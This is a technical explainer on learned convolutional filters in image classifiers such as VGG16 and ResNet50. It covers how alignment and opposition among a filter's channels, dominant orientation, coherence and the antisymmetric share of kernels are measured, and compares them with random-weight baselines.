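# Structure of learned convolutional filters: correlations among channels and orientation selectivity

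## What are filters, kernels and channels?

A convolutional neural network is a neural network that processes an image by sliding small grids of weights across it. Engineers used these networks to recognise written characters in the 1990s, and after 2012 the networks became the standard tool for recognising objects in photographs. Training sets the weights from labelled examples, so researchers have to inspect the grids afterwards to find out what they look like.

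Each unit in a convolutional layer applies a separate grid to each of several input maps and combines the results. In trained networks, the grids belonging to one unit often lie along a common axis, with some pointing one way and some the opposite way. Random grids do not align like this. The most direct evidence comes from a master's thesis, *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (Frija-Altarac, 2025), but it is limited to two older image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50. Describing the pattern exactly requires terms that the literature uses loosely.

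### From input channels to an output channel

A channel is one two-dimensional map of values. A colour photograph enters a network as three channels, one each for red, green and blue. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes channels as different views of the same data, such as the left and right tracks of a stereo recording. Deeper in the network, a layer may have hundreds of channels. Each holds the output of one unit of the preceding layer at every position in the image, rather than a colour.

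A convolutional layer turns its input channels into a new set of output channels under two restrictions, which *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) calls local connectivity and weight sharing. Each output value depends only on a small patch of the input, and the layer applies the same weights at every position, so if an object moves a few pixels to the right, the layer's response to it moves too.

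The weights form a four-dimensional array. In the documentation for PyTorch's *Conv2d*, the convolution routine of a widely used programming library, the dimensions run in the order output channels, input channels, height, width. Write $W_{o,c}$ for the small grid that connects input channel $c$ to output channel $o$, $X_c$ for the input channel itself, and $b_o$ for a single added number, the bias. The output channel is then

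$$Y_o = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_o + \sum_{c=1}^{C_{\text{in}}} W_{o,c} \star X_c\Big)$$

where $C_{\text{in}}$ is the number of input channels and the star stands for sliding the grid across the map. At each position $(x, y)$ the sliding operation multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products:

$$(W_{o,c} \star X_c)(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} W_{o,c}(i,j)\, X_c(x+i,\, y+j)$$

Dumoulin and Visin give an example with two input channels, three output channels and 3 by 3 grids. The weight array has the shape 3 × 2 × 3 × 3, so it contains six grids and 54 weights. To produce the first output channel, the layer slides one grid over the first input channel and another over the second, then adds the two resulting maps position by position. It repeats this with a different pair of grids for each of the other two output channels.

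The last step, rectification (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The layer rectifies after summing over the input channels, so a negative contribution from one channel can cancel a positive contribution from another. If each channel were rectified separately, this cancellation could not happen, and the relative signs of the grids would have a different meaning.

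Strictly speaking, the sliding operation above is cross-correlation. Convolution in mathematics first rotates the grid by 180 degrees. Dumoulin and Visin note that the two are interchangeable when the network learns its weights, since training can arrive at the rotated version. Switching conventions does reverse the measured direction of every grid, but two grids that point the same way under one convention also do so under the other.

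This arithmetic does not require the grids of one unit to resemble each other. Software libraries often compute the whole layer as a single matrix multiplication. In this technique, which *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* explains, the program copies each image patch into a column of one large matrix and flattens the weights to match. If the layer has many input channels, all the weights for one output channel form a single long row. The multiplication works equally well whether or not the grids in that row are related, and they are unrelated before training.

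### Which word means what

*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) has the most convenient definitions. A kernel is the $k$ by $k$ grid that applies to one input channel. A filter is a stack of kernels, one for each input channel, whose summed outputs form one output channel. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), a paper on interpreting networks, uses the same definitions. The small example above has three filters of two kernels each.

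Other authors use these terms differently. Dumoulin and Visin say the whole stack may be called a single three-dimensional kernel. Frija-Altarac often writes "filter" for what Li and colleagues would call a kernel. Readers need to take care here, because the symmetry of one kernel is a different property from agreement among the kernels of a filter. A channel is also commonly called a "feature map" or an "activation map".

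An output channel of one layer is an input channel of the next. One filter produces each channel inside a network, and each filter in the next layer has one kernel that applies to that channel. Li and colleagues relied on this when they made networks smaller by deleting filters. Deleting a filter removes its output channel, so the kernels that applied to that channel in the next layer have no input and can be deleted too. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* describes the same structure as a wiring diagram, with channels as the nodes and kernels as the edges between them.

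### Orientation, direction and sign

Three small kernels are enough to explain what it means for a kernel to point somewhere:

$$E=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}\qquad -E=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\end{bmatrix}\qquad B=\frac{1}{9}\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The first kernel, $E$, detects vertical edges. It gives 3 on a patch whose left column is dark (0) and whose right column is bright (1). On the mirror image of that patch it gives −3, which rectification turns into 0. The second kernel is the negative of $E$, so it gives 3 when the bright side is on the left and 0 after rectification when it is on the right. Both kernels give 0 on a horizontal edge and on a uniform patch, however bright. The third kernel, $B$, blurs the image by replacing each value with the average of its neighbourhood.

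The direction of a kernel is the angle, from 0 to 360 degrees, towards which its weights increase. The weights of $E$ increase to the right, so its direction is 0 degrees, and the direction of $-E$ is 180 degrees. Orientation is only the axis along which the weights increase, so $E$ and $-E$ have the same orientation. They differ in sign, which determines which way along that axis the weights increase. $B$ has no direction because its weights do not increase towards any side. A blurring kernel can still be positive or negative, since $B$ adds the local average and $-B$ subtracts it.

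In signal-processing terms, many kernels mix a DC component, which is the same at every position and has a sign, with a gradient component, which rises steadily across the kernel and has a strength and a direction. For example, adding 1 to every weight of $E$ gives a kernel whose three columns are 0, 1 and 2. None of its weights is negative, but they still rise to the right, so its direction is still 0 degrees. Frija-Altarac builds a gradient at any angle $\theta$ by mixing a horizontal one and a vertical one in the proportions $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, so two numbers are enough to describe the gradient component of any kernel.

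A kernel like $E$ does not distinguish very sharply between angles. Suppose brightness increases steadily across the patch, by one unit per pixel, in a direction $\theta$. Adding the nine products gives a response of $6\cos\theta$, which is 6 when the brightness rises to the right, 3 at 60 degrees, 0 at 90 degrees and −6 at 180 degrees. After rectification, the kernel still responds to some degree to just under half of all directions. Sharper selectivity requires larger kernels or several layers.

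The vocabulary of orientation comes from neuroscience. In papers from 1959 and 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied the receptive fields of single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Farhadi and Kusupati (2023) include both papers in the history of the field in their deep learning lecture slides. According to Frija-Altarac, the 1962 work showed that receptive fields in early mammalian vision respond to oriented edges, and the orientation of image gradients then became a central theme in computer vision. Orientation selectivity is the degree to which a cell, or a unit in a network, responds more strongly at one angle than at others. Researchers often plot it as a tuning curve, which shows how the response changes with some property of the stimulus. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies this standard neuroscientific method to artificial networks. Readers moving between the two fields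 can confuse two angles. Neuroscientists usually give the angle of the edge or bar, but a kernel's gradient is perpendicular to the edge, so the vertical-edge detector $E$ has a horizontal gradient.

The comparison with the visual cortex has some quantitative support, at least for first layers. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fitted Gabor functions to the first-layer filters of a trained network. Gabor functions are striped waves that fade out towards the edges, and they are a common model of orientation-selective cells. The mean correlation between filter and fit was about 93 percent for the 48 filters that matched best, so the figure does not describe the whole layer.

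### Aligned and opposed channels

A filter sums the responses of its kernels, so its response depends on how they combine. Suppose a filter on a colour image has the kernel $E$ in all three channels. A step from black on the left to white on the right raises red, green and blue together, and the filter's response is 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. If the blue kernel is replaced with $-E$, the response to the same step is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. This second filter responds with 9 to a step from blue to yellow, which raises red and green but lowers blue, while the first filter's response to that step is 3.

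The two filters contain kernels of the same strength and orientation and differ only in the sign of one kernel, which turns a detector of light-dark edges into a detector of blue-yellow edges. Two channels are aligned when their kernels have gradients in the same direction, and opposed when the gradients point in opposite directions. A filter is bipolar when its kernels' gradients lie along one axis and point in both directions. Kernels in trained networks never line up perfectly, so applying these terms to them requires a measure of how closely they agree.

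Kernels can only be aligned within a filter that has more than one of them, and in depthwise convolution each filter has just one. PyTorch implements this through a setting called groups, which divides the input channels into separate sets and lets each filter use only one set. With two groups, each filter covers half the input channels. With as many groups as input channels, each filter covers a single channel, and the second dimension of the weight array shrinks to 1. A layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 by 3 kernels has 2,359,296 weights in standard form (leaving out biases) and 4,608 in depthwise form. Findings about alignment within filters therefore cannot apply to depthwise layers, though their individual kernels may still have orientations. The findings also don't apply to layers with 1 by 1 kernels, because a single weight has a sign but no spatial gradient.

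### The networks used as examples

Most examples in this field come from four networks designed to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

- AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, set off the wide adoption of convolutional networks and has first-layer kernels of 11 by 11.
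- VGG16, from the University of Oxford in 2014, has 13 convolutional layers in a plain sequence, with 3 by 3 kernels in the first layer and in all the others.
- ResNet50, from 2015, adds skip connections that carry a layer's input past the next few layers; its first-layer kernels are 7 by 7, and 16 of its later layers use 3 by 3 kernels.
- InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014 and also called GoogLeNet, runs kernels of several sizes side by side in its later layers, after a first layer with 7 by 7 kernels.

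Newer image models overtook these designs years ago. VGG16 is especially convenient for studying weights because each layer feeds directly into the next. In ResNet50, a channel does not always come from a single filter because of the skip connections, so Frija-Altarac compared successive layers only in VGG16.

### Why deep filters are hard to see

First-layer filters are easy to look at because each has three kernels, one per colour, which can be combined as the red, green and blue of a small picture. Researchers have printed such pictures for years, and the edges and coloured blobs in them are easy to see. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) notes that looking at the weights of any other layer is quite uncommon.

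Part of the reason is the number of kernels. In the later layers of VGG16, a filter has 512 input channels and therefore 512 kernels and 4,608 weights, and a layer of 512 such filters contains 262,144 kernels. A filter with 512 channels can't be shown as a single colour image, because no display has that many primary colours. One can print the kernels separately as grey squares, but their order is arbitrary, since swapping two filters in one layer and the matching kernels in the next leaves the network's output unchanged. Neighbouring squares may therefore have nothing in common, and a pattern running through the whole filter may not be visible.

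Voss and colleagues point to a second difficulty, that a deep kernel means little until one knows what its input channel represents. Their example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cars, and broadly to windows above wheels. One would expect its kernels on window-related channels to have larger weights towards the top, and those on wheel-related channels towards the bottom. The two sets of kernels would have opposite vertical gradients, but neither would be detecting an edge in the photograph. A gradient in a deep kernel indicates where in the patch a feature should be, and that feature can be anything the previous layer computes.

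Frija-Altarac gets around the display problem by reducing each kernel to its gradient component and plotting that as a single dot. The dot's distance from the centre gives the gradient's strength, and its angle gives the direction. A filter with 512 input channels becomes a cloud of 512 dots. The cloud should be roughly round if the kernels are unrelated, but if they share an axis, it stretches into a line through the centre, with aligned channels on one side and opposed channels on the other.

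## How are orientation and sign measured across a filter's channels?

A plot with one dot per kernel shows whether a filter's kernels share an axis, but nobody can judge thousands of these plots consistently by eye. Comparing filters requires an angle for each filter's axis and a score for how closely the kernels align with it. Frija-Altarac gives a procedure for finding the angle. The score comes from image analysis, where finding the main orientation in a patch of a photograph is an old problem.

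### From nine weights to one dot

The procedure starts with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a mixture of cosine patterns of increasing frequency. JPEG image compression relies on the same transform. A 3 by 3 kernel has nine weights, so it takes nine patterns to describe it completely. For an $N$ by $N$ kernel $W$, the amount of the pattern with horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$ is

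$$X_{u,v}=\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} W(x,y)\,\cos\frac{\pi(2x+1)u}{2N}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2y+1)v}{2N}$$

If both frequencies are 0, every cosine equals 1 and the formula adds up the weights, which gives the DC component. If $u=1$ and $v=0$, the cosine is 0.87, 0 and −0.87 across the three columns, so the formula gives a scaled difference between the left and right columns. If $u=0$ and $v=1$, it gives the same kind of difference between the top and bottom rows. The plot omits the other six patterns, which describe finer structure such as stripes and checkerboards.

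It helps to scale each pattern to unit length, so that the amounts are comparable, and to choose the signs so that positive values mean weights rising to the right and upwards. For a 3 by 3 kernel the three amounts then reduce to simple sums:

$$d=\frac{\text{sum of all weights}}{3}\qquad g_x=\frac{\text{right column}-\text{left column}}{\sqrt 6}\qquad g_y=\frac{\text{top row}-\text{bottom row}}{\sqrt 6}$$

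Here "right column" means the sum of the weights in that column, and likewise for the others. The right column of the vertical-edge detector $E$ sums to 3 and its left column to −3, so its dot is at (2.45, 0). The dot for $-E$ is at (−2.45, 0), and the dot for the blurring kernel $B$ is at the origin. Reversing both sign conventions would not change the axes, but reversing only one would mirror the plot, so an axis at 13 degrees would appear at 167 degrees.

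In larger kernels, the gradient pattern is slightly curved and steepest in the middle. Across a 7 by 7 kernel, such as those in ResNet50's first layer, the cosine takes the values 0.97, 0.78, 0.43, 0, -0.43, -0.78 and -0.97.

Frija-Altarac's plots show each kernel as a point at $(g_x, g_y)$, and some add the DC component as a vertical third axis. Without that axis, a point near the origin may represent either a weak kernel or a strong one that only blurs.

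### The axis of the cloud

To find a filter's dominant orientation, Frija-Altarac computes the covariance matrix of the dots:

$$C=\begin{bmatrix}\mathrm{Var}(g_x)&\mathrm{Cov}(g_x,g_y)\\ \mathrm{Cov}(g_x,g_y)&\mathrm{Var}(g_y)\end{bmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix point along the cloud's longest and shortest directions, which are perpendicular. The eigenvalues, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, are the variances along those directions, with $\lambda_1$ the larger. The angle of the first eigenvector is the dominant orientation.

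Take a bipolar filter with four kernels whose gradients are (3, 1), (−3, −1), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The first pair lies along an axis at about 18 degrees and the second pair along the horizontal. The mean of the four is zero, and the matrix is

$$C=\frac14\begin{bmatrix}26&6\\6&2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}6.5&1.5\\1.5&0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues of about 6.85 and 0.15, and its main eigenvector lies at about 13 degrees. This angle is closer to 18 degrees than to 0 because longer gradients count more, in proportion to their squared length.

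Every filter has a longest direction, including one with random kernels, so the angle alone is no evidence of a shared axis. The main text of the thesis reports the angle and leaves the tightness of the cloud to the reader's eye. A natural score is the coherence,

$$\text{coherence}=\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

which is 1 if all the dots lie on one line through the centre and 0 if the cloud is equally wide in all directions. The four kernels above score (6.85 − 0.15) / 7, or about 0.96. Some texts on image analysis square the ratio, which would turn 0.96 into 0.92, so readers need to check the definition before comparing two published values.

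In image analysis, the 2 by 2 matrix is called the structure tensor, and it summarises the brightness gradients at neighbouring pixels instead of the gradients of a filter's kernels. *Factorized axis convolutional gated recurrent unit with dynamic adaptive pooling* (2026), a paper on predicting when machine bearings will fail, applies it to a network's feature maps. With the structure tensor, as with filters, an edge or line runs at right angles to the main eigenvector, so a first-layer filter with a dominant orientation of 13 degrees responds best to edges at 103 degrees.

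### Why the mean should stay in

Variances and covariances measure spread around the mean. In the bipolar example the mean was zero, so subtracting it made no difference. Another filter might have kernels that all point roughly the same way, with gradients (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Any sensible measure should give this filter an axis of 0 degrees.

The mean of these gradients is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which all lie on the vertical axis. The covariance matrix therefore gives a dominant orientation of 90 degrees and a coherence of 1. Both values describe the filter wrongly, because subtracting the mean removes the large component that all four kernels share and leaves only the small differences between them.

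The remedy is to average the squares and products of the gradients as they stand:

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\begin{bmatrix}g_{x,k}^2&g_{x,k}\,g_{y,k}\\ g_{x,k}\,g_{y,k}&g_{y,k}^2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The main eigenvector now lies at 0 degrees, and the coherence is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. This uncentred matrix measures spread from zero, as the definition of a dominant orientation requires. *Structuring Line Ensembles with Path-Integrated Fidelity and Structural Inconsistency Fields* (Xue, Paetzold and colleagues, 2026) also uses the second-moment matrix without subtracting the mean, for charts that overlay thousands of trajectories. Averaging the directions of the lines would fail where traffic runs both ways, because opposite directions cancel.

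As written, the formula in the thesis is the centred version. The two versions nearly agree for deep filters with similar numbers of aligned and opposed channels. They can differ a lot in the first layer, where a filter has only three kernels that often all point the same way.

### Doubled angles

The same calculation can be written as an average of doubled angles, which makes its behaviour easier to see. Orientations are awkward to average because they repeat every 180 degrees. Axes at 1 and 179 degrees are almost identical, yet their ordinary average is 90 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular to both. Doubling the angles gives 2 and 358 degrees, which average to 0 on a full circle, and halving that gives the correct orientation of 0 degrees. Doubling also merges opposite directions. A gradient at 18 degrees and its opposite at 198 become 36 and 396 degrees, which are the same angle.

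Complex numbers do this doubling automatically. Write each gradient as $z_k = g_{x,k} + i\,g_{y,k}$. Squaring a complex number doubles its angle and squares its length, so

$$S=\sum_k z_k^2\qquad \theta=\tfrac12\arg S\qquad \text{coherence}=\frac{|S|}{\sum_k |z_k|^2}$$

For the bipolar filter, the four squares are $8+6i$, $8+6i$, 4 and 4. Their sum is $24+12i$, with an angle of 26.6 degrees and a length of 26.8. Halving the angle gives 13.3 degrees, and dividing the length by 28, the total squared length of the gradients, gives 0.96. Both values match the matrix results exactly. *Perceived vertical and eye level as one orientation process* (2026), a study of how people judge which way is up, includes a proof that the two forms are equivalent.

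Coherence cannot distinguish a bipolar filter from one whose kernels all agree in sign, because doubling the angles discards the difference between a direction and its opposite. A simple additional measure is the length of the gradients' vector sum, computed without doubling, divided by the sum of their lengths. It is 1 if all the kernels point the same way and 0 if the aligned and opposed ones cancel.

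| Gradients | Axis and coherence, mean subtracted | Axis and coherence, mean kept | Length of vector sum ÷ total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (−3, −1), (2, 0), (−2, 0) | 13°, 0.96 | 13°, 0.96 | 0 |
| (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1) | 90°, 1.00 | 0°, 0.80 | 0.95 |
| (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) | none, 0 | none, 0 | 0 |

The third filter in the table has kernels along two perpendicular axes, but its coherence is 0 because the doubled angles cancel. A large set of unrelated kernels would give the same result. Xue and colleagues point out the same weakness for trajectories, where equal eigenvalues can mean either an orderly crossing or noise. Multiplying the angles by four instead of two would detect the perpendicular axes. *Perceived vertical and eye level as one orientation process* uses such a measure for square frames, whose sides have two perpendicular orientations. A low coherence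 therefore rules out one dominant axis but not other structure, so it is worth looking at the plot before calling such a filter random.

### The antisymmetric share of a kernel

The gradient plane leaves out most of what a kernel contains. Frija-Altarac also uses a measure called β², which takes in all the weights of a single kernel. Any kernel $f$ is the sum of a symmetric part $f_s$ and an antisymmetric part $f_a$. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up to that of the whole kernel, and β² is the antisymmetric share:

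$$\beta^2=\frac{\lVert f_a\rVert^2}{\lVert f_a\rVert^2+\lVert f_s\rVert^2}$$

β² is 1 for the edge detector $E$ and 0 for the blurring kernel $B$. For most other kernels, the value depends on how "symmetric" is defined.

In the thesis, a symmetric kernel is one that stays the same under every rotation and reflection of the square. In a 3 by 3 kernel this forces the four corners to be equal, and also the four weights at the middles of the sides. To find the symmetric part, one replaces each corner with the average of the corners and each side weight with the average of the side weights. Applied to an example from the thesis, this gives

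$$\begin{bmatrix}-2&2&-1\\1&-1&3\\-1&0&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1.5&-1\\1.5&-1&1.5\\-1&1.5&-1\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}-1&0.5&0\\-0.5&0&1.5\\0&-1.5&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The squared weights add up to 21 for the kernel, 14 for the symmetric part and 7 for the antisymmetric part. So β² is 7/21, or about 0.33.

The other definition asks only that the kernel stay the same under a half turn, which swaps each weight with the one diametrically opposite. The symmetric part then averages each weight with its opposite:

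$$\begin{bmatrix}-2&2&-1\\1&-1&3\\-1&0&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1&-1\\2&-1&2\\-1&1&-1\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}-1&1&0\\-1&0&1\\0&-1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The squared weights now split into 15 and 6, so β² is 6/21, or about 0.29. Both definitions appear in the shorter version of the work, which Frija-Altarac and the thesis supervisor, Matthew Toews, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. Its main text describes even and odd functions by what happens when a position $x$ becomes $-x$, which is a half turn in two dimensions. The supplementary material uses the full symmetry of the square.

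The gap is small for this kernel but can be much larger for others. A detector of thin vertical lines, with three identical rows of (−1, 2, −1), is unchanged by a half turn, so its β² is 0 under the half-turn definition. A quarter turn makes it a detector of horizontal lines, and its β² is 0.5 under the full symmetry of the square. Frija-Altarac sorts kernels into symmetric (β² up to 0.25), antisymmetric (0.75 or more) and mixed, so this kernel would be symmetric under the first definition and mixed under the second. The gap is even larger for a saddle, with 1 in two opposite corners, −1 in the other two and 0 elsewhere. Its β² is 0 under the half-turn definition and 1 under the full symmetry of the square. The value expected by chance also depends on the definition, so a trained network and its random baseline must be measured with the same one.

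A kernel can have a high β² without a strong gradient. In the worked kernel, the right column sums to 2, the left column sums to −2, and the top and bottom rows have equal sums. The gradient therefore points exactly to the right, with a strength of $4/\sqrt6$, or 1.63. Its square, 2.67, is well under half of the antisymmetric total of 7. The rest of that total comes from finer structure that has no single direction.

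This also affects the plots. The captions in the thesis describe the dots as gradient components, which would put this kernel 1.63 from the centre. The equations for the dominant orientation use the length of the whole antisymmetric part, $\sqrt7$ or 2.65, at the same angle. The two lengths are equal only when the antisymmetric part is a pure gradient. Anyone repeating the measurement has to choose one, and the choice changes how much each kernel counts towards the axis.

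Finally, β² describes each kernel separately, so every kernel in a filter can have a β² of 1 even if their gradients point in many different directions.

### Comparing kernels directly

Two kernels can also be compared weight by weight, with no cosine transform. The signed cosine similarity of kernels $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\,b_{ij}}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The measure is 1 for kernels that differ only in strength, −1 for kernels that are inverted copies of each other, and 0 for kernels with nothing in common. For example, $E$ and $-E$ score −1, and $E$ and $B$ score 0. Because the measure uses all nine weights, it can detect when two channels share a line or a saddle, which the gradient plane does not capture.

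Cosine similarity can miss an opposition when the kernels have a DC component. Adding 1 to every weight of $E$ and of $-E$ changes the rows of the first kernel to (0, 1, 2) and those of the second to (2, 1, 0). Their gradients are still exactly opposite, but their cosine similarity is 3/15, or +0.2, because both kernels now have a positive mean. Subtracting each kernel's own mean restores the value to −1 and makes the measure an ordinary correlation coefficient. This removes only the kernel's own DC component, unlike subtracting the filter's mean gradient, which caused the false axis earlier.

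Correlations suit the first layer, where each filter has only three pairs of kernels. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports correlations for the 64 first-layer filters of ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and interprets a high value as evidence that the red, green and blue kernels detect the same geometry.

A deep filter with 512 kernels has 130,816 pairs of kernels, and averaging their similarities can hide the pattern of interest. If half of the kernels are copies of $E$ and half are copies of $-E$, slightly fewer than half of the pairs score 1 and the rest score −1, so the average is −1/511, which is almost 0. Unrelated kernels would also average about 0. Squaring the similarities before averaging, or taking their absolute values, distinguishes the two cases. The signs of the original similarities can then be used to sort the channels into two groups.

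### One pattern for the whole filter

Principal component analysis finds the one pattern whose scaled copies account for as much of the variation in a set of samples as possible, without comparing the samples in pairs. Finding the dominant orientation is already an analysis of this kind, using two numbers per kernel instead of all nine weights.

Haase and Amthor (2020), in *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions*, applied it to the full kernels of three networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-19 (a slightly deeper version of VGG16), ResNet-50, and Inception v2 (a successor to InceptionV1). They use "kernel" for a whole filter and "slice" for what this report calls a kernel, so the "intra-kernel correlations" of their subtitle are correlations among the kernels of one filter.

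Haase and Amthor applied principal component analysis to each filter separately, treating the kernels for its $M$ input channels as $M$ samples. On average, the first component explained about 50 percent of the variance. This component is a small grid, which they call a blueprint, and each kernel has a score that measures how much of the blueprint it contains. Some kernels have negative scores and look like inverted copies of the blueprint. The analysis therefore identifies aligned and opposed channels without assuming that their common pattern is a gradient.

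Haase and Amthor illustrate the finding with one filter from each network. Each filter has 128 kernels of 3 by 3 weights. In the ResNet-50 example, they count 52 kernels, or about 41 percent, that visibly show the common pattern. That fits the average of 50 percent and means that a large part of each filter does not follow the blueprint.

They then built a layer in which the blueprint is compulsory. Every kernel is a blueprint $B^{(n)}$, specific to filter $n$, multiplied by one number per input channel:

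$$F^{(n)}_m=w_{n,m}\,B^{(n)}$$

An ordinary layer with 128 input channels and 128 filters of 3 by 3 kernels has 147,456 weights. The restricted version has 17,536, with 1,152 for the blueprints and 16,384 for the multipliers. The multipliers must be able to take either sign, so Haase and Amthor place no rectification between the step that applies the multipliers and the step that applies the blueprints.

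The 50 percent figure is broader evidence than the plots in the thesis, since it covers three networks and does not depend on picking out a few strong filters, but it is weaker evidence about orientation, because a blueprint can be a blob or a line as easily as an edge. Haase and Amthor also give no figure for random weights, which matters because having few kernels raises the score whatever the weights are. If the analysis subtracts the mean, the three kernels of a first-layer filter vary in at most two dimensions, so the first component must explain at least half of the variance.

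Principal component analysis normally includes subtracting the mean, but Haase and Amthor do not state whether they did this. If they did, the subtraction would have removed any pattern present at equal strength in every kernel, as in the example with the false axis, and the figure could understate how similar the kernels are. Researchers also use matrix factorisation, a related family of techniques, to visualise weights.

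### Scale, sign and selection

All of these measures depend on the size of a kernel's weights, which often has no meaning by itself in a network with rectification. For any positive number $a$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(az)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so we can multiply a filter and its bias by 5 and divide by 5 every kernel applied to its output channel in the next layer, without changing the network's output for any image.

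Rescaling channels still moves the dots in the next layer. The bipolar filter has gradients (3, 1), (−3, −1), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). If the two channels feeding its last two kernels shrink to a fifth of their size, those kernels must grow to (10, 0) and (−10, 0) to compensate. The dominant orientation then falls from 13 degrees to less than 2, and the coherence rises from 0.96 to 0.98, although the network computes the same function.

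Such rescaling does not change the directions of the individual gradients, because $a$ must be positive. It also does not change β² or the cosine similarity of any two kernels, since both divide by the kernels' own lengths. One way to keep the dominant orientation fixed is to scale every gradient to unit length first, which gives 9 degrees and a coherence of 0.95 for this filter both before and after the change. However, a kernel too weak to matter then counts as much as a strong one. Another option is to multiply each kernel by the typical size of the values in its input channel, which requires running images through the network.

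In ResNet50, though not in the standard VGG16, batch normalisation can reverse a filter's sign. This step follows a convolution and brings each output channel to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies it by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another learned number. If $\gamma$ is negative, all the filter's signs are reversed, so a filter stored as $E$ in every channel acts like $-E$. Its channels stay aligned with each other and its axis doesn't change, but a filter that would respond to light on the left according to its stored weights responds to light on the right instead. Multiplying the stored weights by $\gamma/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread that the normalisation divides by, gives the weights that the network effectively applies.

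Normalisation also makes a filter's size nearly meaningless. Doubling all of a filter's weights doubles the spread of its output, and the division cancels the change. This matters for the thesis because Frija-Altarac analysed only the top 10 percent of filters in each layer, ranked by the square root of the sum of their squared weights. Frija-Altarac reasoned that most filters contribute little and that size is a fair guide to importance, an assumption taken from Li and colleagues' work on deleting filters. In VGG16, a filter's size is somewhat related to its output, subject to the rescaling described above, but in ResNet50 the ranking would need to account for the normalisation.

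The thesis counts symmetric and antisymmetric kernels only among the strongest 10 percent of channels within the strongest 10 percent of filters. In one of VGG16's later layers, that is about 2,600 of 262,144 kernels. The plots of bipolar filters include only the five strongest filters in a layer, so they don't show whether the other filters have a common axis.

Ranking by size can also favour filters that score well only because one kernel is much stronger than the rest. For example, a filter might have one kernel whose gradient has length 10 and ten more with gradients of length 1 in arbitrary directions. In the doubled-angle sum, the strong kernel contributes 100 and the others at most 10 in total, so the coherence is at least 90/110, or 0.82, even if no two of the weak kernels agree. Computing the score again with all gradients scaled to unit length would reveal such a filter, because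 the strong kernel would then count for only one eleventh of the total.

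## How much alignment would chance produce?

Random kernels rarely score zero on any of these measures. By the thesis's definition, most random 3 by 3 kernels are more than half antisymmetric, and three random gradients often lie near a common axis. A trained network's score therefore means little without a baseline score from weights with no learned structure. For freshly initialised weights, most of these baselines follow from simple geometry.

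### The antisymmetric share of a random kernel

Before training, software usually draws each weight independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) or uniform (flat) distribution with a mean of zero. A 3 by 3 kernel has nine weights, so it is a point in a nine-dimensional space. A kernel with Gaussian weights is equally likely to point in any direction in that space. Each axis in any set of perpendicular axes therefore accounts on average for a ninth of the sum of squared weights, and the expected β² can be found by counting dimensions.

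The symmetric part of a 3×3 filter, which is unchanged by any rotation or reflection of the square, has three dimensions because it has one value for the centre, one for the four corners and one for the four sides. The remainder has six dimensions. *A Unified Framework for the Mechanics of Information* (Shukla and Toews, 2026) uses the same three groups and describes them as shells, with the positions in each shell equally far from the centre.

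A sum of $k$ squared Gaussian values follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, and the share of one such sum in the total of two follows a Beta distribution. Frija-Altarac uses this to derive

$$\beta^2=\frac{\chi^2_6}{\chi^2_6+\chi^2_3}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(3,\,1.5)\qquad\text{mean}=\frac{3}{3+1.5}=\frac23$$

Under half-turn symmetry the count is different. The centre and the four pairs of opposite weights give five symmetric dimensions, and the differences within the four pairs give four antisymmetric ones. β² then follows Beta(2, 2.5), with a mean of 4/9. The two distributions divide random kernels very differently among the thesis's categories:

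| Definition of symmetry | Symmetric (β² ≤ 0.25) | Mixed | Antisymmetric (β² ≥ 0.75) | More than half antisymmetric (β² > 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full square | 3% | 57% | 40% | 78% |
| Half turn | 21% | 70% | 9% | 40% |

Frija-Altarac writes in one place that random kernels start out predominantly antisymmetric, and in another that mixed kernels dominate with a skew towards antisymmetry. The second description fits the thesis's categories, while the first is true only in the sense of the last column and for the full symmetry of the square. Under the half-turn definition, most random kernels are more than half symmetric.

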